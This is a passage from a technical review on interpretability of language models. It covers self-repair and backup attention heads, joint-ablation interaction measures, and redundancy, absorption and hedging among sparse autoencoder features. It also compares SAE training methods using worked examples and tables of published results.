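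Suppose that subtracting a feature's contribution lowers the logit of the right answer by only 0.1. The simplest explanation is that the later layers don't use the feature. Another is that a second feature, active on the same token, carries the same information. A third is that the later layers compensate for the removal and restore much of the output, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. They named this effect after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late feedforward layers normally lowered the logit of the model's most likely next token, so if they lower it less after an ablation, that also hides part of the damage. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique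 that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

Later work found self-repair in many models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on a wide range of pretraining text and found that self-repair was imperfect and noisy, and that its amount varied between heads. They traced part of it to a small set of neurons that normally cancel the outputs of earlier components, and part to normalisation, which can scale up the remaining contributions when a head is removed.

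The best-documented case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the earlier example where John gives something to Mary. The prompt mentions both of them, and the model has to complete it with her name. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name-movers help write this name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those backups at their original outputs, so that they could not compensate, lowered the logit difference by another 0.57.

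Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can't always identify a backup. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. They differ only after the component that the backup would replace is removed.

### Removing two features together

The joint-ablation test removes feature A, then feature B, then both, on the same prompts. If *E* is the resulting drop in logit difference, the interaction is

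$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

which is zero when the two effects add up. All the numbers below are invented.

| Relation between A and B | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Sum of single effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Backups | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | +1.2 |
| Needed together | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.9 |

Suppose two features back each other up. Each adds 0.1 directly to the logit difference, and a later unit adds 1.2 as long as at least one of them is active. Removing one feature lowers the logit difference by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. Now suppose the two features are needed together. Each again adds 0.1 directly, but the later unit adds 0.9 only when both are active. Removing either one lowers the logit difference by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. Removing both lowers it by only 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, because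 removing the first feature already eliminates the later unit's 0.9.

We can also measure how B's effect changes once A is removed. For the backups it grows from 0.1 to 1.3, and for the features needed together it shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1. Gong and colleagues search for backups by removing a whole set of components and then measuring how much each candidate's effect grows. In the IOI circuit, ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model. Removing the name-movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

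Some papers use "redundancy" to mean that removing several features together has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied SAE features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the summed effect on later features, and removing three had 0.59 times. Features that are needed together would also give ratios below 1, so this result is not evidence that the features act as backups for each other.

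The measure itself may explain some of the apparent redundancy. Kendiukhov's circuit tracing uses Cohen's *d*, an average change divided by a measure of spread. Suppose the joint tests also use it, with the spread of the change across cells, and the features cause equal and independent changes that add up. Two features then double the average change but increase its spread only by a factor of √2. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects would be 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples, even if the features didn't interact.

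Measuring loss can also make independent features look like backups for each other. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls this synergy, although we would expect the same pattern from backups. But loss is a curved function of the logits. If the right token has a probability of 0.9, lowering its logit by 1 raises the loss by 0.16, while lowering it by 2 raises the loss by 0.49. Two features with additive effects on that logit would therefore appear to interact. On Spanish and Japanese text, where the effects were smaller, the joint effect was close to the sum, which this explanation also predicts. Measuring logit differences instead of loss avoids the problem.

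### Dormant backups and counterweights

A positive interaction doesn't show that a dormant component has switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a component that appears to compensate has usually been counteracting the removed signal all along. They studied four language models judging whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carry just over half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons from normal (λ = 1) through absent (λ = 0) to reversed (λ = −1), and measured the contributions of later neurons and directions. Most fitted a straight line:

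$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Suppose the core adds 2 to the logit difference and a counterweight adds 0.2 − 0.5λ. The intact difference is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Removing the core's signal leaves 0.2, a drop of 1.5. Removing the counterweight raises the difference to 2, a drop of −0.3. Removing both leaves 0, a drop of 1.7, so the interaction is 1.7 − 1.5 + 0.3 = +0.5. The interaction is positive even though the counterweight follows the same rule throughout. In this example, the counterweight can be identified because removing it alone raises the logit difference, but removing one with a large enough constant part would not.

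Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit also followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The results at the in-between strengths are evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is gone, though they don't rule out other smooth curves. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backup heads' response grew gradually as more name-movers were removed.

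### How far feature effects add up

Testing every pair of features would take too many runs, so Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) sampled random subsets in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They took the 16 features with the highest codes at one token, kept or removed each one at random, and measured the output for 384 combinations. They then calculated the share of the variation that no sum of single-feature effects could explain. If we keep each feature half the time, this residual is 27% for the backups in the table and 25% for the features needed together. A high residual therefore indicates that features interact, but not whether they are backups or are needed together.

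The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but many residuals were small. In the main comparison of three models on six tasks, including IOI, the single-feature model ranked unseen combinations with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.996. Rotated versions of the same features, which span the same subspace, interacted more in every comparison. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 2.2% for the SAE's features and 12.0% for the rotated ones. Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues steered a model on a difficult question-answering benchmark, where pairwise terms raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

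Strong backups among a token's most active features therefore seem uncommon in the main tasks. But a small residual doesn't rule out self-repair, because a component in a later layer that counteracts the signal in proportion to its strength shrinks every feature's effect while leaving the effects additive.

### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reports apparent redundancy among SAE features in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 IOI prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. In the causal stage of the study, Munigety removed the most selective features together.

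| Features removed | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The small average drop from removing the ten most selective features is what we would expect without any backups, though Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for this task. The ten features all belong to different names, so only about one of them matters on any given prompt. Their separate effects, each measured on prompts where the feature's own name was the answer, sum to 6.51 logits. Averaged over 16 names, that is 0.41, close to the observed drop of 0.39. Accuracy adds little evidence, because it had already fallen to 98.4% after the first removal, and one error in 64 prompts would give that figure.

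Removing a name's own feature lowers the logit difference on its prompts by only about 0.7, out of roughly 3.7. One possible explanation is that the selection missed other relevant features. The fifteen features account for 30.7% of the variance in the activations, while the full SAE accounts for 99.7%. On eight names that were not in the training prompts, the most active features were 103, 179 and 181, none of which is among the ten most selective. The SAE therefore also has more general name features, which the test left in place. The remaining information about the name is more likely to be in such features than in the SAE's small reconstruction error, although much of the variance that the fifteen features miss may concern places, objects or sentence structure.

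The model may instead have a second route to the answer. Later attention heads can still copy the name from its original position in the prompt, and the IOI backup heads compensate when the name-mover heads are missing. To separate the two explanations, we could take prompts whose answer is "Mary" and remove the Mary feature alone, the general name features alone, and then both. Repeating this with the later backup heads held at their original outputs would show how much they compensate.

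The effect of removing a feature can also depend on the prompt's wording. When Munigety rephrased the prompts, the features stayed active at similar strengths, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the name "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. Munigety expects such partial effects to be typical of language models, but removing small sets of features has had large effects on other tasks, such as in-context learning.

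### How dictionary training creates overlap

Features can also overlap because of how SAEs learn. Splitting is the simplest case. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Each feature handles its own tokens, so neither is a backup for the other. But if we remove just one and average over all tokens that start with "l" or "L", the effect will look small.

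Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature still looks complete. In another Gemma Scope SAE, the same study found a broad feature that is active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", so removing it would change nothing on that word. A narrower feature for "short" is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the broad feature's is, but its code is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of that information. Removing the narrow feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the "starts with S" component was first taken out of the feature's direction.

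The sparsity penalty encourages both absorption and combined features such as "blue square" because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that hedging instead occurs when an SAE has too few features and mixes correlated concepts to reduce its reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has only one feature for two perpendicular concepts, and the second concept is present in 20% of the cases where the first is. If the feature represents only the first, the average squared error when it is active is 0.2. Adding 0.2 units of the second concept lowers the error to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. In the paper's toy experiment with these probabilities, the learned direction contained the second concept at about a quarter of the first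 one's strength.

One test for hedging in Gemma 2 2B added 64 new features to trained SAEs and continued the training. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift along the new one. These shifts exceeded a random baseline at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, though they were much larger in narrow SAEs. When several features each contain a little of the same concept, removing one leaves the others in place and also disturbs concepts we didn't mean to change. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging.

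Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that features active on a large share of tokens often come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder rows and decoder directions. They scored each feature by multiplying its encoder cosine and its decoder cosine with every other feature and taking the highest product, which is close to 1 for near-opposites. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-identical features would also score close to 1, but the researchers did not observe any. Because feature activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line, one for each side. Removing one feature therefore deletes only half of the quantity's range.

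Features with similar decoder directions aren't necessarily duplicates, as the two apostrophe features show. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts two features in one SAE as redundant if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7. In standard ReLU SAEs, about a fifth of the 100 features that the paper ranks as most dominant belonged to such a pair. But pairs in the most dominant quarter of the dictionary had an average encoder cosine of only 0.43, compared with 0.66 for other pairs. The features in a pair can back each other up only on tokens where both are active. According to the paper, encoder similarity can't establish that overlap without activation data.

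### The same information at several layers

The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so SAEs trained separately at each layer often learn features for the same information. These features lie one after another on the same path, so they don't act as backups for each other. If we remove the information at layer 6, it may never reach layer 12. In that case, when a layer-12 SAE encodes the edited activation, there is nothing left to remove, and removing both features has no more effect than removing the first. If we instead subtract the layer-12 feature's contribution recorded in the original run, we remove the same information twice.

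Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, reduce this repetition by training each later SAE only on what the previous selected layer doesn't predict. For activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ from two layers, they fit a matrix *A* and a vector *c* and train the second SAE on

$$r_2 = h_2 - (A h_1 + c)$$

A residualized SAE reconstructs $h_2$ by applying the same map to the reconstruction of $h_1$ and adding the second SAE's output. The table compares it with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of 65,536 features on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with *k* from 40 to 320.

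| | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, lowest to highest over *k* | 82.3% to 90.2% | 78.0% to 86.4% |
| Average cosine with the most similar feature, *k* = 80 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Accuracy of classifiers using five features, *k* = 40 | 84.9% | 87.9% |

Residualized SAEs reconstructed less of the activations than ordinary SAEs but often preserved the model's predictions better. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers and gave each SAE the original activations as input, the residualized SAEs had the lower loss at every *k*. At *k* = 320 their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unedited model. In a more realistic test, where errors from earlier replacements fed into later layers, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest *k*, and residualized SAEs did better only at *k* = 160 and 320.

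To measure how the layers interact, Poduval and colleagues took the loss increase from replacing all the layers at once and subtracted the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. For ordinary SAEs the result was strongly negative, especially at low *k*, meaning the joint damage was much smaller than the sum. This is what we would expect if several layers lose the same information. For residualized SAEs the result was much closer to zero from *k* = 80 upwards. When they removed features linked to a chosen concept at all four layers at once, residualized SAEs changed the intended classifier more selectively up to *k* = 160, and the two kinds were about equal at *k* = 320.

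The smaller interactions suggest that the layers repeat less information, but other factors could contribute. Once the model's predictions are useless, further damage adds little to the loss, so replacements that each do severe damage will together raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, even if they destroy different information. The residualized SAEs also have an advantage in the later layers. Their reconstruction at the fourth layer builds on up to 4*k* active features from all four SAEs, while an ordinary SAE has only its own *k*.

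## Comparing dictionaries trained by different methods

We can compare ordinary and residualized SAEs by their loss without checking whether their features correspond. Many comparisons between training methods use only loss, because features are harder to match when the dictionaries differ in more than their random seed.

### How the training method affects a comparison

Matching every feature one to one requires dictionaries of equal size. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 principal components, while the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on it began with 46,080 features, so a one-to-one matching would leave at least 45,312 of those features without a partner. One principal component might also correspond to two SAE features with opposite directions, because a component's code can be negative and an SAE feature's can't.

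Differences in sparsity can make features look different even when their directions are identical. Suppose feature A is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, and feature B is active on all of those tokens and some others, a fraction *q* in total. If each feature has a constant code whenever it is active, the cosine between their codes is

$$\rho = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p\,q}} = \sqrt{p/q}$$

By Li's formula, two features with the same direction can meet the tolerance of 0.25 only if ρ is at least 0.866, so B can be active at most a third more often than A. In a TopK SAE with *k* = 64, the average feature is active twice as often as in an equally wide SAE with *k* = 32. At that ratio, ρ is 0.71 and the layer error is at least 0.5. Real codes vary, and the additional tokens probably have low codes, so the effect should be smaller.

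A large gap in sparsity between two dictionaries can make matching their features meaningless. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares the features that reinforcement learning amplified most in five types of SAE. The TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs agreed with each other at a decoder cosine of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs agreed with each other at 0.81, but matches between the two families were close to random. The TopK SAE had 32 active features per token, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more than 5,000, so the study limits its claims about matching features to the sparse types.

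Sparsity also affects how much each ablation removes. Suppose two SAEs both reconstruct an activation of squared length 80 exactly, using perpendicular contributions of equal size. If one uses 20 features and the other uses 80, each contribution has a squared length of 4 in the first SAE and 1 in the second. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so removing one feature from the sparser SAE would cause about four times the divergence if later layers are equally sensitive to every direction. The sparser SAE's features would look more important only because it uses fewer of them.

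In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), ablating TopK features did more damage than ablating JumpReLU features when the SAEs came from different language models, but the ranking reversed on Gemma 2 2B with equal dictionary widths. Sparsity may still explain part of the gap on Gemma 2 2B, because the JumpReLU SAEs had 14, 26 or 95 active features per token and the TopK SAEs had 25, 50, 75 or 100. Two JumpReLU SAEs from different sources also differed greatly, with median damage of 2.06 and 0.51 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so the type of SAE is only one of several possible causes.

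### What to hold fixed and what to report

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend matching the average sparsity, the training data and the way the edit enters the model. They also recommend recording how each method scales its decoder directions, because this changes the size of the codes. The layer matters too. In a benchmark they discuss for controlling the output language of Llama 3.1 8B, a direction computed from the raw activations at layer 20 scored 84.5, and one built from SAE features at layer 25 scored 42.3. Because the layers differ, we can't attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

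According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), studies of Gated and TopK SAEs often differ in how they match widths, measure reconstruction quality, and handle features that never activate.

Comparing dictionaries at one matched sparsity isn't enough, because the result can change with the sparsity chosen. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and measured the average cosine similarity between features of the same dictionary. The two types behaved alike when few features were active per token, but when many were active, the similarity rose much less in the JumpReLU SAEs. These SAEs were also much better than the BatchTopK ones at detecting chosen concepts with a few features. Results for a single type can vary just as much with sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which a TopK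 SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features at *k* = 20 but only 23.4% at *k* = 50.

We usually can't match both sparsity and loss, since one method may need fewer active features for the same loss. A study should therefore compare dictionaries at equal sparsity and again at equal loss, or report a range of settings. For each dictionary, it should give:

- the width and the number of features that are ever active
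- the average number of active features per token
- the explained variance, and the increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation
- the size of each contribution removed, and the effect of removing random features of similar size from the same dictionary

Amplification also needs a stated rule for choosing the strength. If the dictionaries' widths differ too much for one-to-one matching, we can compare groups of features instead.

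### SAEs and principal components

Cunningham and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023, using PCA and the IOI task on layer 11 of Pythia-410M. They ran the model on a base sentence and on a target sentence with a different indirect object, such as "Vanessa" instead of "Bob". They then moved selected features of the base sentence to their values in the target sentence:

$$x' = x + \sum_{k \in F} (\bar{z}_k - z_k)\, d_k$$

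Here *F* is the set of selected features, and $z_k$ and $\bar{z}_k$ are the codes of feature *k* in the base and target sentences. For PCA, components replace features. For each method, a separate automated search determined the order in which to add features to *F*. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the edited output and the target output on 50 examples.

Reaching a given divergence took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components, and the edits were smaller in total. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to explain it.

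The SAEs' advantage over PCA can't hold at every level of accuracy, because moving all 1,024 principal components to their target values reproduces the target activation exactly, while moving every SAE feature leaves the base sentence's reconstruction error in place. SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed less accurately and levelled off at a higher divergence. The experiment shows that SAE features localise this behaviour more compactly than PCA does, but it doesn't match individual features with components.

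### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

PCA is a weak standard of comparison because its components have no reason to correspond to the concepts in a task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a stronger one for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They labelled each prompt with the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which name comes first, then calculated one feature for each value of each attribute. For example, the feature for prompts whose indirect object (IO) is Mary is

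$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

which is the average activation on those prompts minus the average on all prompts. The overall average plus three such features, one per attribute, approximates the activation on any prompt. To change the indirect object from Mary to John, we subtract the Mary feature and add the John feature. Makelov and colleagues made these edits at groups of attention heads that perform known steps of the task.

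An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it would with the activation from a real prompt containing the new name. This gives every dictionary the same reference, whatever its features are.

SAE features have no labels, so Makelov and colleagues used a greedy search to choose features separately for each SAE. The search removed or added up to two features to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the real prompt. In a stricter version, the features had to be good detectors of the old and new values.

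An SAE could pass this test without separating the attributes. If it had a separate feature for each combination of names and positions, swapping its only active feature would replace the whole activation. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty were much worse than the supervised dictionary at these edits, while Gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. The standard SAEs still reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, so good reconstruction did not guarantee good control. The competitive results came from SAEs trained only on IOI prompts, and the TopK SAE used three active features, the same number as the supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs trained on general text did even worse.

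This test comes closer than most to showing that dictionaries have interchangeable effects, because it compares every edit with the same reference output. If two dictionaries each have an edit accuracy of 90%, their edits must produce the same next token on at least 80% of prompts. But the test compares only the most likely token, so two edits can agree on that token while changing the other logits differently.

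As a control, Makelov and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder directions at their starting values, and the frozen SAE performed significantly worse. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well as trained ones at causal editing and at detecting concepts, according to the summary by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Studies that compare methods by how well they control the model should therefore include a frozen SAE as a baseline.

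### SAEs trained to preserve the output

End-to-end SAEs are the clearest example of how dictionaries can perform equally well with different features. Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty to train ordinary SAEs, end-to-end SAEs and a third kind that also matches later layers' activations, all on GPT-2 small. The table compares layer 6 SAEs that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

| SAE trained to match | Active features per token | Features ever active | Increase in loss |
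|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 40% as many active features as the ordinary one. The third kind needed 53% as many, and the smallest dictionary of the three. Results at layers 2 and 10 were similar. When Braun and colleagues instead compared SAEs with the same number of active features, the loss increase from each new kind was less than 45% of the increase from the ordinary kind. The new kinds took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably close the gap.

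Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different features, while ordinary SAEs and end-to-end SAEs also trained to match later activations learned similar features across seeds. The purely end-to-end features also had low average similarity to those of ordinary SAEs, and one group barely resembled any ordinary feature. The SAEs that also matched later activations were much closer to ordinary SAEs, but their features fell into two groups, one with close counterparts in ordinary SAEs and one without.

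End-to-end training lets decoder directions vary in ways that have little effect on the output. Suppose the later layers ignore the second coordinate of a two-coordinate activation. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of only 0.6, and with identical codes their layer error is 0.8. However, the second direction has the same effect on the output as the first, scaled by 0.6, so the output error is only 0.16 and the pair passes. Decoder cosine may therefore underestimate functional equivalence more between end-to-end SAEs than between ordinary ones.

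The features might also work through different computations. With the end-to-end SAE inserted, activations in every later layer were much further from their original values than with the ordinary SAE. This could be because harmless components stay in the residual stream, or because the model produces its output through a computation it doesn't normally use. Penalising differences in later layers reduced them to nearly the ordinary SAE's level, and SAEs trained with that penalty also agreed across seeds. We would have to match end-to-end features from different seeds by their codes or output effects, then ablate them, to find out whether they are interchangeable.

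Ordinary SAEs also contained more near-duplicate features. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.166 higher than in the end-to-end SAE and 0.04 higher than in the third kind. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign of more feature splitting, which suggests that some fine distinctions in ordinary SAEs help reconstruct activations but matter little for the model's predictions.

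### Benchmarks for many types of SAE

Later work compared more methods on more tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced eight measures of SAE quality in *SAEBench*. For a March 2025 update, they trained seven types of SAE at three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and six sparsity levels. They trained these SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

One measure, RAVEL, tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French. A trained mask selects which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

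With 20 to 200 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL, on absorption and on two tests that remove features linked to a concept, but they were slightly worse at reconstruction. Their advantage was clearest at the largest width and may disappear in smaller dictionaries. Absorption increased with dictionary width in every type of SAE except Matryoshka SAEs.

Five types of SAE, including TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated, were often hard to tell apart on these measures. They may still have learned different features, since TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, for example, differ considerably in how many features reappear across seeds.

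The training procedure can also change how SAE types rank on the benchmark. In the first release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other types. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the ReLU training procedure, these SAEs had the most absorption. The researchers believe the earlier result came from a large number of features that never activated.

### Feature effects as clouds of logit changes

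Hoang and colleagues took three of the 65,536-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from this collection, one each of the ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka types, and studied what their features do to the output. They remove the same feature on up to 64 prompts and treat the resulting logit changes as a cloud of points. After scaling every change to length one, they check for progressively looser kinds of structure:

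- all the changes point in one direction
- they lie along one line but point both ways
- they form a few clusters, each with its own direction
- they lie in a subspace of a few dimensions, possibly after subtracting their average

If none of these fits, the effect is diffuse or has no defined structure. The method edits each SAE's own reconstruction, so the effects of different SAEs start from slightly different activations.

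The researchers expected the structure to depend on what a feature does. They call a feature "value-like" if it carries stored information, such as a city's country, and "pointer-like" if it helps with an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. They used RAVEL's mask to select value-like features and analysed those with at least eight usable prompts.

| Value-like features | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
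|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Analysed | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| With some low-dimensional structure | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| With a single direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |

A single direction was rare in all three SAEs. A larger percentage of the selected features were structured in the TopK SAE than in the ReLU SAE, but the ReLU selection contained more structured features in total. The mask selected about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary and only 4% of the TopK dictionary, so the ReLU selection may include many features that matter little for the task, which could explain its lower percentage.

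To find pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues used four tasks that the model has to learn from the prompt. In sequence copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. In word content, trigger words in a list determine the answer. PrOntoQA uses rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin". In token translation, the model sees a few translated words and has to translate another. They selected features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of examples, and on at least 90% of queries for at least 90% of prompt formats.

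This gave 239 selections, counting a feature again for each task and SAE. Of these, 159 had no defined structure, 74 were diffuse, three had a single direction, and three had effects in a low-dimensional subspace. A feature without a single direction can still do a consistent job. For example, a pointer-like feature that helps copy a word from the prompt has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. We therefore need to compare the logit changes of two such features prompt by prompt, because averaging over prompts first would remove most of the effect.

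Hoang and colleagues found that some features served several tasks. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of shared features by the number selected for either task. The highest overlap was 0.40 for TopK, 0.36 for Matryoshka and 0.13 for ReLU, and they concluded that ReLU SAEs reuse features less. But this measure is always low when the two sets differ greatly in size. The ReLU score compares 25 word-content features with 78 PrOntoQA features, of which about 12 are shared, or almost half of the smaller set. For Matryoshka, about 8 of the 14 features in the smaller set are shared. Reuse may therefore differ less across SAE types than the scores do.

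### Removing the features for in-context tasks

Hoang and colleagues then removed all the features selected for a task at once, at the last token of the prompt. For this test they kept the reconstruction error. They used only examples that the intact model answers correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, with features of similar activation frequency and strength. Each cell below gives the number of features removed, the resulting accuracy and, in brackets, the average accuracy after removing the random sets instead.

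| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word content | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| PrOntoQA | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Token translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, and always by more than it did with the random sets. For example, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy on the word-content task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets left it at 93.6%. This is strong evidence that each SAE contains features that matter for these tasks, although it doesn't show that every selected feature is necessary.

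Removing ReLU features did the least damage on every task, even though the ReLU sets were the largest or tied for largest. The selection rule may have missed important ReLU features that are active less consistently. Shrinkage could also contribute. If an L1 penalty reduces a feature's activation from 5 to 4, the missing 1 becomes part of the reconstruction error, and an ablation that keeps the error does not remove it. Comparing the sizes of the removed contributions would show how much these explanations matter.

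The experiment removed each SAE's own features and measured accuracy. It did not match features between SAEs or swap one set for another, so it did not test whether features from different SAE types are interchangeable. Removing the TopK set for word content had almost the same effect on accuracy as removing the Matryoshka set, but this is weak evidence that the two sets do the same thing. The two ablations caused errors on 81.6% and 80.1% of examples, so they must both cause errors on at least 61.7% of examples, and would do so on about 65% by chance.

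A direct test would compare, for each example, the logit changes from removing the nine TopK features with those from removing the 14 Matryoshka features. A second test could replace one group's contribution with the other's and check whether this restores the model's original answers, using random groups of features as controls.

### Performance, shared features and interchangeable effects

None of the results below comes from removing matched features or groups from two types of dictionary and comparing the full logit changes.

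| Methods compared | Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and PCA (Cunningham and colleagues) | Edits needed to reach a target output on IOI | SAE needs fewer and smaller edits | Better performance for SAEs; no test of shared features |
| SAEs and supervised dictionary (Makelov and colleagues) | Changing a name or position with two features | TopK and Gated SAEs competitive; L1 SAEs worse | Similar performance for TopK and Gated; partly interchangeable effects, judged by the top token |
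| Ordinary and end-to-end SAEs (Braun and colleagues) | Loss and decoder cosine | Similar loss with 40% as many active features; low similarity | Equal performance with few shared features |
| Ordinary SAEs and SAEs that match output and later activations (Braun and colleagues) | Same | Similar loss with 53% as many active features; some close counterparts | Equal performance with some shared features |
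| Seven SAE types (Karvonen and colleagues) | Eight quality measures | Matryoshka best on four; several others hard to separate | Similar performance for several types; no test of shared features |
| Five SAE types (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*) | Decoder cosine of the most amplified features | About 0.30 among sparse types; near random between sparse and dense | Weak similarity among sparse types; no test of effects |
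| TopK and JumpReLU (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*) | Damage from ablating features | JumpReLU does more damage at equal width | A difference in effect size, possibly due to sparsity or training recipe |
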